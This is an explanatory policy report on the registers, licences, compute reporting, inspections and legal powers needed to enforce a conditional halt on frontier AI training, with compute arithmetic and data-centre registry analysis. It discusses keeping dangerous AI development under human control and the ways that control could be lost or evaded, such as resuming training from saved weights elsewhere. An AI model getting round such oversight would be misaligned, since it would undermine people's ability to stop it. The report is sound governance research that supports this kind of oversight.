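# The enforcement machinery an AI training halt needs before it is triggered

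## What a dormant halt on AI training is

A dormant halt obligation is a duty, already written into a law or treaty, to stop certain kinds of AI training, but it applies only after a defined event called the trigger. The training must stop upon activation, the moment when an authority declares that the trigger has been met. Researchers and campaigners have proposed such duties for "frontier" AI, meaning the most advanced models under development at a given time.

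The duty to halt training can be stated in one sentence. Carrying it out is harder, because on the day of activation an official has to say which buildings the halt covers, who may enter them, and what happens to an operator who refuses. The answers depend on the halt's standing machinery, which is the registers, licences, reports, inspectors, equipment and legal powers that a state has kept in working order beforehand.

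Some of the buildings are easy to find. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks a site in New Carlisle, which Amazon owns and the AI company Anthropic uses, as the largest. It could draw about 1,037 megawatts in November 2026, while the city of San Diego draws about 800 on average. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tracks such sites through satellite images, permits and other open sources, and its wider list covers 99 of them. But when it opened its public database, the 13 large American data centres in it held only about 15 percent of the AI computing capacity that chipmakers had delivered worldwide, so an official using that list alone could not have located the other 85 percent.

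### Compute, training and thresholds

Most plans for a halt rely on controlling computing capacity, or compute, because it is much easier to count than ideas or software. Training a large AI model takes thousands of specialised chips. These chips come from a concentrated supply chain, and a state can count and withhold them.

The basic unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single step of arithmetic. Regulators count the total FLOP used to make a model, and they measure the speed of a chip or a building full of chips in FLOP per second. Because AI chips differ greatly in speed, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, multiples of one widely used Nvidia chip. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines one H100-equivalent as 990 trillion operations per second. Its draft treaty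 would require monitoring of every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. A cluster is a group of chips networked closely enough to work on one training run.

At its rated speed, one H100 would need about 320 years to perform 10^25 operations, and a hundred thousand would need 28 hours. Real training runs take longer because they reach only part of the rated speed, but the sites are growing. Epoch AI finds that the record for the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The record was about 760,000 H100-equivalents in May 2026, and sites of more than a million are projected for later in the year. A million H100-equivalents would perform 10^26 operations in 28 hours at rated speed, or in under four days at a third of that speed. A halt order that takes two weeks to reach the right site could therefore arrive after the run is over.

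Training creates or changes a model by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. Inference is running the finished model, as when someone asks a chatbot a question. Scher and colleagues define training to include both the first large run (pre-training) and later adjustments such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. All of this training can happen on the same chips that serve customers. Epoch AI's estimates for five leading developers cover research, training and inference together.

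That overlap determines what sort of halt a state can order. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) describes a range of options, from shutting the chips off completely to permitting some workloads after verifying them. A complete shutdown is a blunt halt, which also stops every service that runs on those chips. A selective halt stops only the prohibited training, but someone has to be able to distinguish that training from the permitted work alongside it. The paper adds that if a dangerous model already exists when the halt comes, governments would have to control inference as well, because stopping training does not deal with that model.

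A compute threshold is the amount of training computation above which a rule applies. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold for models "with systemic risk" at 10^25 FLOP. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold for developers at 10^26. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train and xAI's Grok-3 about 5 × 10^26. By mid-2025, it had identified 33 public models at or above 10^25. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028, and Epoch AI concludes that regulators must either handle a growing number of models or keep raising the threshold.

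Thresholds are popular because more training compute tends to produce a more capable model, and because capability is hard to predict before a model exists. But they are a rough guide. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^25 FLOP to train today would take about 10^24 in two years, and a fixed threshold would miss it. Outsiders also often don't know which side of the threshold a model falls on. Developers published too little about several of the 33 models for a direct calculation, so Epoch AI estimated their compute from test scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It could not rule out that another 22 models were over the threshold too. Such estimates are good enough for a chart, but an official who has to order one company to stop and let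 another continue needs the developers' own records.

### The conditional treaty

The idea of a duty that applies only once a condition is met came into AI policy largely through AI companies. A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment describes "if-then commitments". Under these, if a model has a certain dangerous capability, such as guiding a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the developer delays deployment or development until certain protections are in place. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had by then published voluntary frameworks along these lines.

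In a late 2024 article for TIME, the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, proposed that countries, including at least the United States and China, agree to halt potentially unsafe training within their borders once AI comes too close to escaping human control. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would judge what counts as too close. Existing models would be unaffected. Developers could still build more general systems if they showed a regulator that the risk of losing control was below, say, 0.002 percent a year, a figure the article takes from nuclear reactors.

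*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) develops this into a list of treaty provisions. The treaty would require oversight of AI development above a compute threshold, which the paper does not specify. The safety institutes would choose the threshold, decide how to calculate it, revise it, and add other measures if compute alone proved too crude. The thresholds in other proposals the paper reviews range from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. A treaty at the bottom of that range would cover far more developers and buildings than one at the top.

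Safety institutes or other public bodies would test any model above the threshold at intervals during its development, with access to some or all of its inner workings. Accredited private auditors could check the developer's information security and risk management. Cloud companies would have to verify their customers' identities and report how much compute each one uses. States would verify compliance by tracking chip sales, looking for data centres remotely, and inspecting sites.

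The pause is the last step in this chain. If the institutes determine that a model poses an unacceptable risk, whether through loss of control, another malfunction or malicious use, the states party to the treaty must ensure that its development stops. Leaving enforcement to governments is sensible, since the institutes cannot enforce a halt themselves, but it means that the order has to pass between institutions when time is shortest.

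The trigger is not fully defined. Scholefield and colleagues want the institutes to be convinced that a model is safe enough, and they want a pause when the institutes find that it is not. An institute could easily be neither convinced nor able to show that the model is dangerous. The provisions do not say what happens then, or when the institutes of two countries disagree. Such cases look likely because the testing of AI models is, by Scholefield and colleagues' own account, an immature science. They report the British institute's view that its tests cannot certify a system as safe.

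The scope of the halt also narrowed between the two versions. The 2024 article describes halting any potentially unsafe training in a country, while the 2025 provisions describe pausing the model that failed. The difference greatly affects how many buildings an official has to list. Pausing one model may involve a single company and a handful of sites, most of which the auditors already know. A general halt covers every cluster that could carry out a prohibited run, including those whose owners have never met an auditor.

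### What changes when the duty sleeps

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that favours a global halt, instead propose a ban that applies as soon as their draft enters into force. It covers training runs above 10^24 FLOP and further training of existing models above 10^23. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. The draft would also gather large clusters into monitored facilities. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded the 10^24 limit, including DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

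Under this draft, a training run that exceeds the limit without an exemption is a violation, even if nobody has shown that the run is dangerous. An inspector can establish the violation by comparing the run's size with the limit. The conditional treaty permits the same run until someone makes a finding about risk, and a developer with billions of dollars at stake has a strong reason to contest that finding.

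The two proposals overlap. The conditional treaty's audits and reports would operate from the first day, so only the pause would be dormant. The MIRI draft also contains a conditional pause, since its technical body can suspend permitted runs if monitoring finds worrying capabilities. The proposals differ in how much of the enforcement gets regular use. A state that polices a standing ban discovers gaps in its list of clusters early, while a state with a dormant duty may discover them only during the emergency, unless it has rehearsed.

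Scher and colleagues argue against waiting because nobody can reliably predict when a model will acquire dangerous capabilities, so a halt that waits for evidence may come after the dangerous model exists. They add that chips will have spread in the meantime and governments may have built secret facilities. Epoch AI's figures support the point about hardware, since the largest known site grew more than ninefold between August 2024 and May 2026. The secret state facilities are conjecture, and Scher and colleagues say that large ones probably did not exist when they wrote.

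The main argument for a dormant duty is that people who disagree about AI risk can both agree to it. As the Carnegie Endowment primer points out, people who expect a dangerous capability soon and people who expect it never can accept the same if-then commitment, since the second group expects it to cost little beyond running tests. Sceptics have no such reason to accept an immediate ban, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their draft does not exist. But the commitment costs sceptics little only if tests are the main expense. If it has to work on the day it is activated, they are also paying for registers and inspectors that they expect never to need.

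### Building the capacity before deciding to use it

A state can also build the means to halt AI training without promising to halt. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, use the term "off switch" for the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure needed to shut down dangerous AI projects worldwide if a legitimate authority decides to. They mention the US government, the UN Security Council or a coalition of states as possible authorities, and they expect the switch to have levels, with halts of different lengths covering different activities. Malo Bourgon of MIRI told a Canadian parliamentary committee that building an off switch would not mean shutting down all AI development, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca.

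Barnett and Scher want both the switch and the halt, but they argue that people who disagree with them about extinction could still support the switch, because the same monitoring would help against terrorism and the spread of dangerous capabilities. They acknowledge that somebody could abuse the switch for authoritarian ends and that false alarms would be costly. Some support has come from inside the industry. Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that society should be able to stop the creation of a superintelligence if it wants to, but currently has no way to do so.

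A dormant halt on AI training is an obligation to stop training once an agreed trigger occurs. It is related to an off switch, which is the capacity to stop without a duty to do so, and a state can have either without the other. A state with only the switch still has to decide, after a warning, whether to stop. A dormant obligation settles that political argument in advance, at least on paper, but a treaty can contain the duty while no signatory has a single trained inspector. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says humanity has yet to develop the ability to monitor and restrict AI development, and MIRI thinks the infrastructure could take years to build. If that is right, a state that signs a dormant obligation but delays building the infrastructure has in practice agreed to a halt that starts years after the trigger.

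The machinery has five parts:

- A register records where the large clusters are, how big they are, and who owns and operates them.
- A licence makes the right to run a large data centre depend on conditions, which can include obeying a halt order and letting inspectors in.
- Reporting duties require developers to keep and file compute accounts, the records of how much compute they have and what each share of it is doing.
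- Inspection puts trained people and measuring equipment into the facilities to confirm that prohibited training has stopped.
- Halt powers give a named authority the legal right to order the stop, with penalties for anyone who defies it.

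## Which parts cannot wait for the trigger

A state does not need all five parts on the day it signs. It could build some of them after activation, while a rougher halt is already holding. A part has to exist beforehand if getting it working would take longer than the delay the halt can tolerate, or if waiting could destroy the chance to build it. For example, inspectors who take a year to recruit and train cannot help enforce a halt that must hold within a week. Chip sales records meet the second condition because they cannot be recovered once dealers have thrown them away.

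In 2025, Barnett and Scher left open the research question of which components of an off switch need to be developed well in advance and which a government could set up with little notice. They also asked whether a US president who wanted to halt AI development tomorrow could do so.

### How late a halt can be

At its rated speed, an H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second, and a real training run might achieve 40 percent of that. At 40 percent, a cluster of 100,000 H100s performs about 3.5 × 10^24 operations a day and reaches 10^26 in about 29 days. A cluster ten times as large reaches it in under three days. The table shows how much training each cluster could do between activation and the halt taking effect.

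| Delay | 100,000 H100s | 1,000,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 30 days | 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP | 1.0 × 10^27 FLOP |
| 180 days | 6.2 × 10^26 FLOP | 6.2 × 10^27 FLOP |

In three days the smaller cluster could train a new model up to the EU's threshold for systemic risk. In 30 days it could pass 10^26 FLOP. Only one known model had reached that level by February 2025, but Epoch AI projects around 30 by the start of 2027. In 180 days the cluster could use more compute than it took to train Grok-3. Clusters this large are no longer rare. At the end of May 2026, Epoch AI's data included more than 20 sites with at least 100,000 H100-equivalents, including one in China and one in Malaysia.

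These figures assume that the run starts on the day of activation. A run already under way leaves less time. The tolerable delay in days is the training left before the danger point, divided by the amount the cluster does in a day. Suppose officials fear what a model trained with 10^26 operations could do, and the run has used 8 × 10^25 when they declare the trigger met. The smaller cluster would finish the rest in just under six days, and the larger one in about 14 hours. If the largest sites keep doubling in capacity every seven months, the time available at those sites will also halve every seven months.

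Nobody knows where the danger point is, so a state has to choose a tolerable delay without being able to calculate it. But the arithmetic does rule out including anything that takes months to build in the first response to a run at one of these sites.

### From the order to a lasting stop

When the halt is triggered, a state has to locate the clusters, issue the order, stop the work, confirm that it has stopped, and keep it stopped. The delays in the first three steps add up, so all three have to fit within the six days or 14 hours in the example.

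The register serves the first step. Scher and colleagues give a timetable for finding clusters under their draft treaty, and it closely follows the time that a cluster of each size would need to reach the treaty's limit of 10^24 operations:

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Target for registering clusters of this size |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | under 3 hours | day 1 |
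| 10,000 | 1.2 days | day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | year 2 |

Scher and colleagues assume chips that run about two and a half times as fast as in the example above, because they count operations in a less precise number format. For most cluster sizes, the state finds the cluster shortly before it could finish a prohibited run, but it may be too late for the largest in the table, since a cluster of 100,000 chips could pass the limit before the first day is over. They therefore want authorities to be monitoring every cluster above 1,000 H100-equivalents before the agreement enters into force. Their day 1 timeline is achievable only because most of the searching happens beforehand.

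A state that starts from public information would begin well short of that, since Epoch AI's data covered only 26 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of March 2026, according to *Largest AI Data Center*. The missing sites are mostly smaller, but they can still train large models given more time.

Halt powers serve the second step by settling who may give the order. An operator that accepted a halt as a condition of its licence also has fewer grounds to contest the order when it arrives. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI might cause a catastrophe, lists four things a shutdown plan must identify: what to stop, who can authorise the stop, how connected systems will respond, and which functions need independent alternatives to keep them going. A government can do this paperwork years ahead at little expense, but doing it for the first time during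 an emergency could use up the whole tolerable delay.

Stopping the work is physically the quickest step if the operator cooperates, and penalties exist for operators that don't. Inspectors then confirm the stop. They use compute accounts to see what each part of the site was doing beforehand, so they know what should have changed.

Keeping the work stopped requires every part of the machinery for as long as the halt lasts. The register has to be updated when owners buy or move chips, and inspectors have to return. Controls on compute may not be enough. Scher (2026) argues in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that a lasting halt would also cover algorithms and data, because progress in one can make up for restrictions on another. He catalogues 28 possible ways to check that researchers comply, including whistleblowers, search warrants and reviews of training code, and says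 some are not ready for use.

### Chances that close for good

The other half of the test concerns things that a state can lose by waiting. The fullest treatment is by Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, which asks how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI even if they later wanted to. Barnett describes 15 pathways in four groups:

- Governance of hardware fails because states lose track of existing chips or of new production, or because owners learn to defeat the monitoring.
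- Training thresholds stop working because better algorithms, new methods or training spread over many small clusters let developers build dangerous models without a large monitored site.
- A developer trains or releases a catastrophically dangerous model.
- Restraint becomes politically unworkable, for example because society depends on AI or because rival states refuse verification.

Barnett rates five of the pathways as almost impossible to reverse. Two are algorithmic progress and the arrival of new methods, and the other three involve dangerous models. Training leaves many copies of a model on many chips, and there is no proven way to show another state that every copy is gone. A model that needed 100,000 chips to train may run on a handful. Barnett rates six more pathways as difficult to reverse, including losing track of existing chips and of new production. He rates the remaining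 four as reversible, including the political influence of AI companies and states' refusal of verification.

Registers and inspectors mainly protect against the hardware failures, which Barnett thinks a state could undo with difficulty. They do little to prevent the five developments that he thinks a state could hardly undo at all. This is a problem for a dormant obligation, because those developments can continue before it is triggered. The ratings are, however, one researcher's judgement.

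Barnett also says no reliable indicator precedes a point of no return. For example, nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or how to measure whether a system could drive dangerous AI research by itself. He concludes that governments should act early instead of waiting for clearer signals. Like Scher and colleagues' case against waiting, this reasoning counts against relying on a trigger.

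A sceptic could reply that if nobody can see the point of no return, nobody can show that it is close, and that the same argument would have justified the spending five years ago or would justify it five years from now. Barnett answers that the early measures cost little today. This answer is stronger for tracking chips than for most of the other measures, because some evidence suggests that states are already losing the chance to track them. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Trade statistics can disagree for innocent reasons, but the gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Scher and colleagues think it likely that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Even 100,000 would equal the smaller cluster in the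 delay example, although the chips may be spread across many sites.

### What to build first

Barnett and colleagues list 35 technical measures that a halt might use and grade how ready each one is. "High" means that no technological hurdle stands in the way, "medium" that real-world use would take significant effort, and "low" that not even a working prototype exists. They grade 15 measures high, 12 medium and 8 low.

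Readiness is not the same as lead time. Tracking chip shipments gets a high grade, but a state that begins on the day of activation still has to reconstruct years of sales. Shutting down a chip factory gets the same grade and can safely wait a few weeks, because the chips it would have made are not yet training anything. The lead-time test therefore sorts the measures differently:

| Measure | Readiness | When a halt needs it |
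|---|---|---|
| Tracking chip shipments | High | Before activation, because records disappear and chips scatter |
| Deciding which runs and data centres the halt covers | High to medium | Before activation, because the order depends on it |
| Inspecting and monitoring data centres | High | Before activation, because inspectors need training and access |
| Reports on capabilities, outside testing, whistleblower channels | High | Before activation, because officials need them to judge the trigger |
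| Controls on chipmaking equipment | Medium | Before activation, because new factories are hard to undo |
| Security for model weights | Medium | Before activation, because nobody can recall a stolen model |
| Monitoring built into chips | Low | Work must start early, but a blunt halt can do without it |
| Moving chips into fewer sites | Medium | Afterwards, since large sites can stay where they are |
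| Shutting down chip factories | High | Within weeks or months |
| Defining and banning dangerous research | Medium | Within months |
| Monitoring consumer hardware | Low | Later, and perhaps never |

Barnett thinks restraint lasting more than a few months would probably need a research ban. He adds that such a ban would be far less effective if AI systems could do the research themselves, so it may not be possible to wait a few months before imposing one.

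The time available for measures that can wait until after the trigger also depends on other countries. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. In that time a state might finish a register, for which their draft allows 120 days, but it could not develop secure monitoring inside chips. Scher and colleagues expect that work to take two to five years, with perhaps one or two more to retrofit existing chips if the state has already tracked them.

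### Blunt and selective halts

The amount of machinery a state needs on the first day depends mostly on which kind of halt it orders. For a blunt halt that shuts down whole sites, officials need a list of the sites, the authority to order them off, and inspectors who can check that the chips are not running. The inspectors don't need to read any code or know what the chips were computing, because an idle data centre draws far less electricity and gives off far less heat than a busy one.

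A selective halt needs all of that, plus a way to tell training from inference and compute accounts that inspectors can check against what the chips are doing. Barnett and colleagues rate data-centre monitoring as highly ready, but their grade covers both kill-switches and attempts to classify workloads from outside measurements. The grade is plausible for kill-switches but looks generous for classification, since Scher and colleagues call research on verification nascent. Under their draft treaty, if monitoring falls short, the operator must power the chips off and inspectors must keep verifying that they stay off, which turns a selective halt into a blunt one.

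A blunt halt would also stop inference, so chatbots, coding tools and business software running at the affected sites would fail. Many of those sites' owners would have had no part in the dangerous run. Epoch AI says most AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI. It estimates that OpenAI has about 1.7 million H100-equivalents of computing capacity, roughly a twelfth of the 20.2 million that chipmakers had sold worldwide through 2025. A government could spare the uninvolved sites by shutting down only those with a history of frontier training, but a developer might then rent chips at a spared site and continue there.

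A state could also cut off services broadly at first, then restore them site by site as inspectors become able to check each one. This fits the sequence Barnett and Scher describe, in which a short-term pause allows time to build what a long moratorium needs. Starting this way would let a state sign a dormant obligation before the monitoring technology is ready.

The weakness of that plan is that officials may be reluctant to order such a blunt halt. If they can only switch everything off, they have to weigh the certain loss of every AI service at those sites against a warning that may be wrong. Selective monitoring lets them stop training and leave the chatbots running, so the decision is easier and a false alarm does much less damage. A halt can work without selective monitoring, but a government that has this monitoring is more likely to order the halt in time.

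### Could a government simply cut the power?

A sceptic might say that a frightened government could halt training without standing machinery, because the largest data centres are impossible to hide and a few telephone calls to power companies would cut off their electricity.

This is mostly right for the largest sites in a state's own territory. Epoch AI estimates that three American sites could each draw more than 800 megawatts in November 2026, and power lines of that size are easy to find. Scher and colleagues think a government could locate the large data centres in days or weeks, and shutting them down would probably cause little collateral damage. Barnett and colleagues call it relatively straightforward to shut down AI systems confined to data centres.

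Days or weeks may still be too long. In two weeks, a million H100s would perform about 4.8 × 10^26 operations, close to the total used to train Grok-3. Backup generators could also keep some chips running after the grid connection is cut. If the government wants to stop everything at once, the scale is another problem. The 99 sites that Epoch AI covers have a total capacity of 20.4 gigawatts and typically use 60 to 80 percent of it, or 12 to 16 gigawatts. That is more than New York City's peak demand of 11 gigawatts. The sites are spread over several grids, but grid operators would want to plan for a loss of demand that large.

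Keeping a training run stopped is harder than cutting its power. Developers save copies of a model throughout its training, and Barnett notes that the weights of the top open models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A developer with a saved copy and access to another cluster could resume the run from where it stopped. To prevent that, officials would need to know where the other clusters are and who is using them, and they would need people at the disconnected site to make sure nobody removes the chips. A power cut also has no effect on clusters abroad. Stopping those would require the cooperation of a foreign government, which would probably want its own inspectors to confirm that the American sites were off.

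## Registers of AI chips and large computing clusters

A developer can move a saved model to another cluster and resume training there, so a halt is only as complete as the officials' register of clusters.

On the day a halt is activated, officials need to know each site's address, who can switch its chips off, and how quickly it could finish a dangerous run. Epoch AI's open data on large AI data centres offers a rough model for such a register, although its researchers work from outside and cannot demand answers. The table lists the fields a halt would need and shows how completely Epoch AI had filled them in for 96 sites.

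| Field | What officials use it for | Filled in Epoch AI's data |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of the chips | Deciding whom the order binds | 90% of sites |
| Operator of the building | Reaching the people who can switch the chips off | No such field |
| User | Tracing whose model is in training | 74% of sites |
| Address | Sending inspectors | 85% of sites |
| Chip type and count | Working out how fast the site can train | 248 dated entries, mostly estimates |
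| Network | Judging whether the chips can work on one run | No such field |
| Power supplier | Cutting the electricity if the operator refuses | 20% of sites |
| Date of last check | Judging how stale the entry is | All 576 status entries |

A register needs separate entries for owner, operator and user because they are often different companies. At the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. An order served on OpenAI would bind the company that trains the model, but another company might have to shut down the hardware. Epoch AI's *Methodology* notes that AI companies' deals to rent compute at a given site are often secret, which helps explain why the user column has more gaps than the owner column.

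A hundred thousand chips can train one large model only if fast links join them. Epoch AI's rule of thumb treats buildings less than about 10 kilometres apart as one data centre, whether or not a network connects them. That works for measuring an industry, but an official choosing which sites to close first needs to know how the chips are linked.

### How officials could fill it

Manufacturers' sales records are the best place to start a register, because a few companies design most of the world's AI chips and each legal sale has a buyer who can be recorded. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates these sales from company accounts, analysts' figures and press reports, and the top of most of its 90 percent confidence ranges is about twice the bottom. A government could get much more precise figures by requiring manufacturers to hand over their records.

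Officials can work out how many chips they still have to find by subtracting the number they have located from the total sold. This works only if the total is reliable. If the true total could be a third lower or 50 percent higher than the estimate, nobody would notice that 5 percent of the chips were missing.

Sales records also don't show where chips go after the sale. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* puts Google's share alone at about 5 million H100-equivalents. Officials could therefore trace most of the world's AI compute to its owners by writing to five companies, but they would still have to ask which buildings it was in. Chips can also change hands after the first sale. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah,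 Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a global registry with a chain of custody for chips, identity checks on buyers, and checks on a chip's location after the sale.

Customs data can expose a break in that chain, such as the gap of more than $3 billion between Chinese and Malaysian records of the same server trade. But a dollar figure doesn't show how many chips were involved or which building they ended up in.

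Operators know the address, chip count and network layout of their sites, so a single declaration can fill almost every field in the register. But if an operator doesn't declare a site, officials learn nothing about it unless they have other evidence.

Much of that evidence is visible from above. Epoch AI's researchers look for cooling equipment outside the building, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse. After they read that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched satellite images for freshly cleared land and compared the buildings there with a known Amazon site in Indiana. Backup generators usually burn diesel, so operators normally also need a local air-quality permit, which lists the number and size of the generators.

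To work out the number of chips, the researchers then count the cooling units, estimate how much heat each can remove, and convert the total into the electrical power of the computers inside. They divide that by the power each chip needs, with an allowance for the rest of the server. For a Google building in Omaha, their capacity estimate of 210.5 megawatts, based on seven cooling towers with two fans each, almost exactly matched the figure in a permit.

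Epoch AI's analysis suggests that 80 percent of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The errors can be larger when the equipment is unfamiliar. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the researchers used their model for the wrong type of cooler and got 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet can hold tens of thousands of chips. The type of chip is usually a guess too, based on what the owner was buying about three months earlier. These estimates are good enough for deciding which site to visit first, but they don't replace counting the chips.

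Chips can also support a location check. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip returns a signed reply that no other device can produce, and the server times the exchange. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. The check can reveal that a chip has left the region where its buyer promised to keep it, but not the chip's exact location.

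The Chip Security Act, as Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, would require location checks on advanced chips exported from the United States, starting 180 days after enactment. Because the requirement applies to exports, it would do little to help officials locate chips that American companies install in the United States.

### How small a cluster to record

The cut-off for registration determines how many entries the register has and how much computing power an owner can hold without being listed. The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues sets it at 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Two American bills set it far higher.

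Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616) in December 2024. It would have covered data centres capable of 10^20 operations per second. Senator Bernie Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would stop the construction of AI data centres, sets its threshold by electrical power instead. It covers sites above 20 megawatts that can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack or that use liquid cooling. It also covers any site that develops or runs AI models "at scale", whatever its power, but the bill doesn't define "at scale".

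These tests use different units, so comparing them takes conversion. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so the 2024 bill's cut-off equals about 50,500 H100s. On 16-bit numbers the chip runs at half that speed, so the cut-off doubles to about 101,000. The bill doesn't specify which format to use. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents. An American site of that size would have to report if the cut-off were measured in 8-bit operations, but not if it were measured in 16-bit operations.

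The amount of computing a site's electricity supply can support depends on how efficient the chips are. Epoch AI's figures imply that each H100-equivalent at Abilene needs about 0.8 kilowatts for computing, and the Horinger figures imply 2.1. Cooling and other overheads add about 30 percent on average across the sites in Epoch AI's data. A 20-megawatt site could therefore hold 7,300 to 19,000 H100-equivalents.

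The table compares the cut-offs, including the 500-kilowatt line from the European Union's energy reporting scheme. Its figures are based on each chip achieving 40 percent of its 16-bit speed. The last column gives an upper limit on the number of clusters covered, calculated by dividing the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents by the size of the smallest cluster covered. The real numbers are much lower because most chips are in large sites.

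| Cut-off | Smallest cluster covered (H100-equivalents) | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP | Maximum number of clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | 16 | 5 years | 500 years | 1.3 million |
| EU energy reporting, 500 kW | 240–620 | 7 weeks to 4 months | 13–34 years | 33,000–84,000 |
| Moratorium bill, 20 MW | 7,300–19,000 | 1.5–4 days | 5–13 months | 1,100–2,800 |
| S. 5616, 10^20 per second | 50,500 | 14 hours | 2 months | 400 |

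If the registration threshold is 16 chips, an unlisted owner would need about five years to reach the MIRI draft's training limit. The draft's own timetable gives two years because it assumes faster chips. A threshold this low would make the register very long, since a university department or a start-up can own a $500,000 machine.

The 2024 bill has the opposite problem, because its list of data centres would leave out sites able to train the models it regulates. The owner of 50,000 H100s would not have to report anything, yet could train a model with 10^26 operations, the threshold at which the bill begins to regulate models, in about two months.

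A power test is easier to enforce because the electricity company already meters the site, but it weakens as chips improve. A site just under 20 megawatts can do more training every year without its owner having to file anything under this test. A cut-off in operations per second keeps the speed threshold fixed, but it covers more and more sites as ordinary hardware gets faster. A state could limit the paperwork by having sellers report every AI chip and requiring full declarations only from larger clusters.

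Neither bill would give officials a chip count. S. 5616, which lapsed when that Congress ended two weeks later, would have required owners to report only a facility's location and the owner's name. The moratorium bill would require quarterly public reports on each AI data centre's energy, water, noise, wages and financing. Officials could estimate the number of chips from the energy figure, but the estimate would be as uncertain as Epoch AI's.

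### The lists that exist

Epoch AI's coverage launched in November 2025 with 13 sites, which held about 15 percent of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives 44 percent across 86 sites in September 2026, and its estimate for 3 December was 46 percent across about 99 sites. The latest 13 sites added only about two percentage points. Smaller sites add less, and the world total kept growing as manufacturers delivered new chips.

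The 46 percent figure is uncertain, with a 90 percent confidence range of 30 to 79 percent. Epoch AI calculates it by comparing the compute it has located with its estimate of the compute sold, and both could be wrong. Epoch AI says it misses many data centres below 100 megawatts, which together could hold a significant amount of compute. It also mostly leaves out sites that opened before 2024.

Epoch AI's list may be nearly all a government needs to start a register of the largest sites. Colossus 2 in Memphis currently ranks first, with about 1.5 million H100-equivalents and 1,246 megawatts for computing equipment. New Carlisle is second by power, with 1,037 megawatts, and Abilene is second by compute, with about a million H100-equivalents. A state could take these sites' names from the list in an afternoon and spend its effort on operators, networks and smaller clusters.

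The European Union has a compulsory register of data centres, but built it to measure energy and water use. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) sets up the reporting. According to DLA Piper's *EU Commission proposes new data centre sustainability rating label*, the duty applies to data centres whose computing equipment has an installed power demand of at least 500 kilowatts. Operators had to file their first reports by 15 September 2024 and their second by 15 May 2025, and must file one every year after that.

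About 770 facilities reported in the first round, roughly 36 percent of those eligible according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Renewables represent 87% of energy consumption in EU data centres*. The deadline fell a year after the EU adopted the underlying directive, and the European Commission published its analysis in July 2025, 22 months after adoption.

National governments were part of the problem. The Green Web Foundation's *What we've learned about the sustainability of datacentres in Europe* explains that an operator in Ireland reports to the Irish regulator, which passes the data to the Commission. The Irish Examiner's *Report criticises Ireland's 'struggle to implement necessary systems'* adds that no member state could supply full information. The number of eligible sites, just over 2,000, is itself an estimate. A regulator in that position can't write to every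 operator that failed to report, because it doesn't know who they all are.

The EU's energy survey is a warning for anyone planning to build a register after activation. The MIRI draft allows 120 days, and the EU took three times as long just to reach its first deadline. Governments would presumably work faster in an emergency, but operators have much more reason to hide from a halt than from an energy survey.

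The 36 percent also counts buildings, not computing capacity. If the missing data centres were mostly small, the EU may have captured well over a third of the capacity. AI compute is so concentrated that five owners, if they cooperated, could register most of it within weeks. The EU's experience is a better guide to the 29 percent of AI compute that belongs to everyone else. For that share, a state starting from nothing could easily still be missing most of the entries after 120 days.

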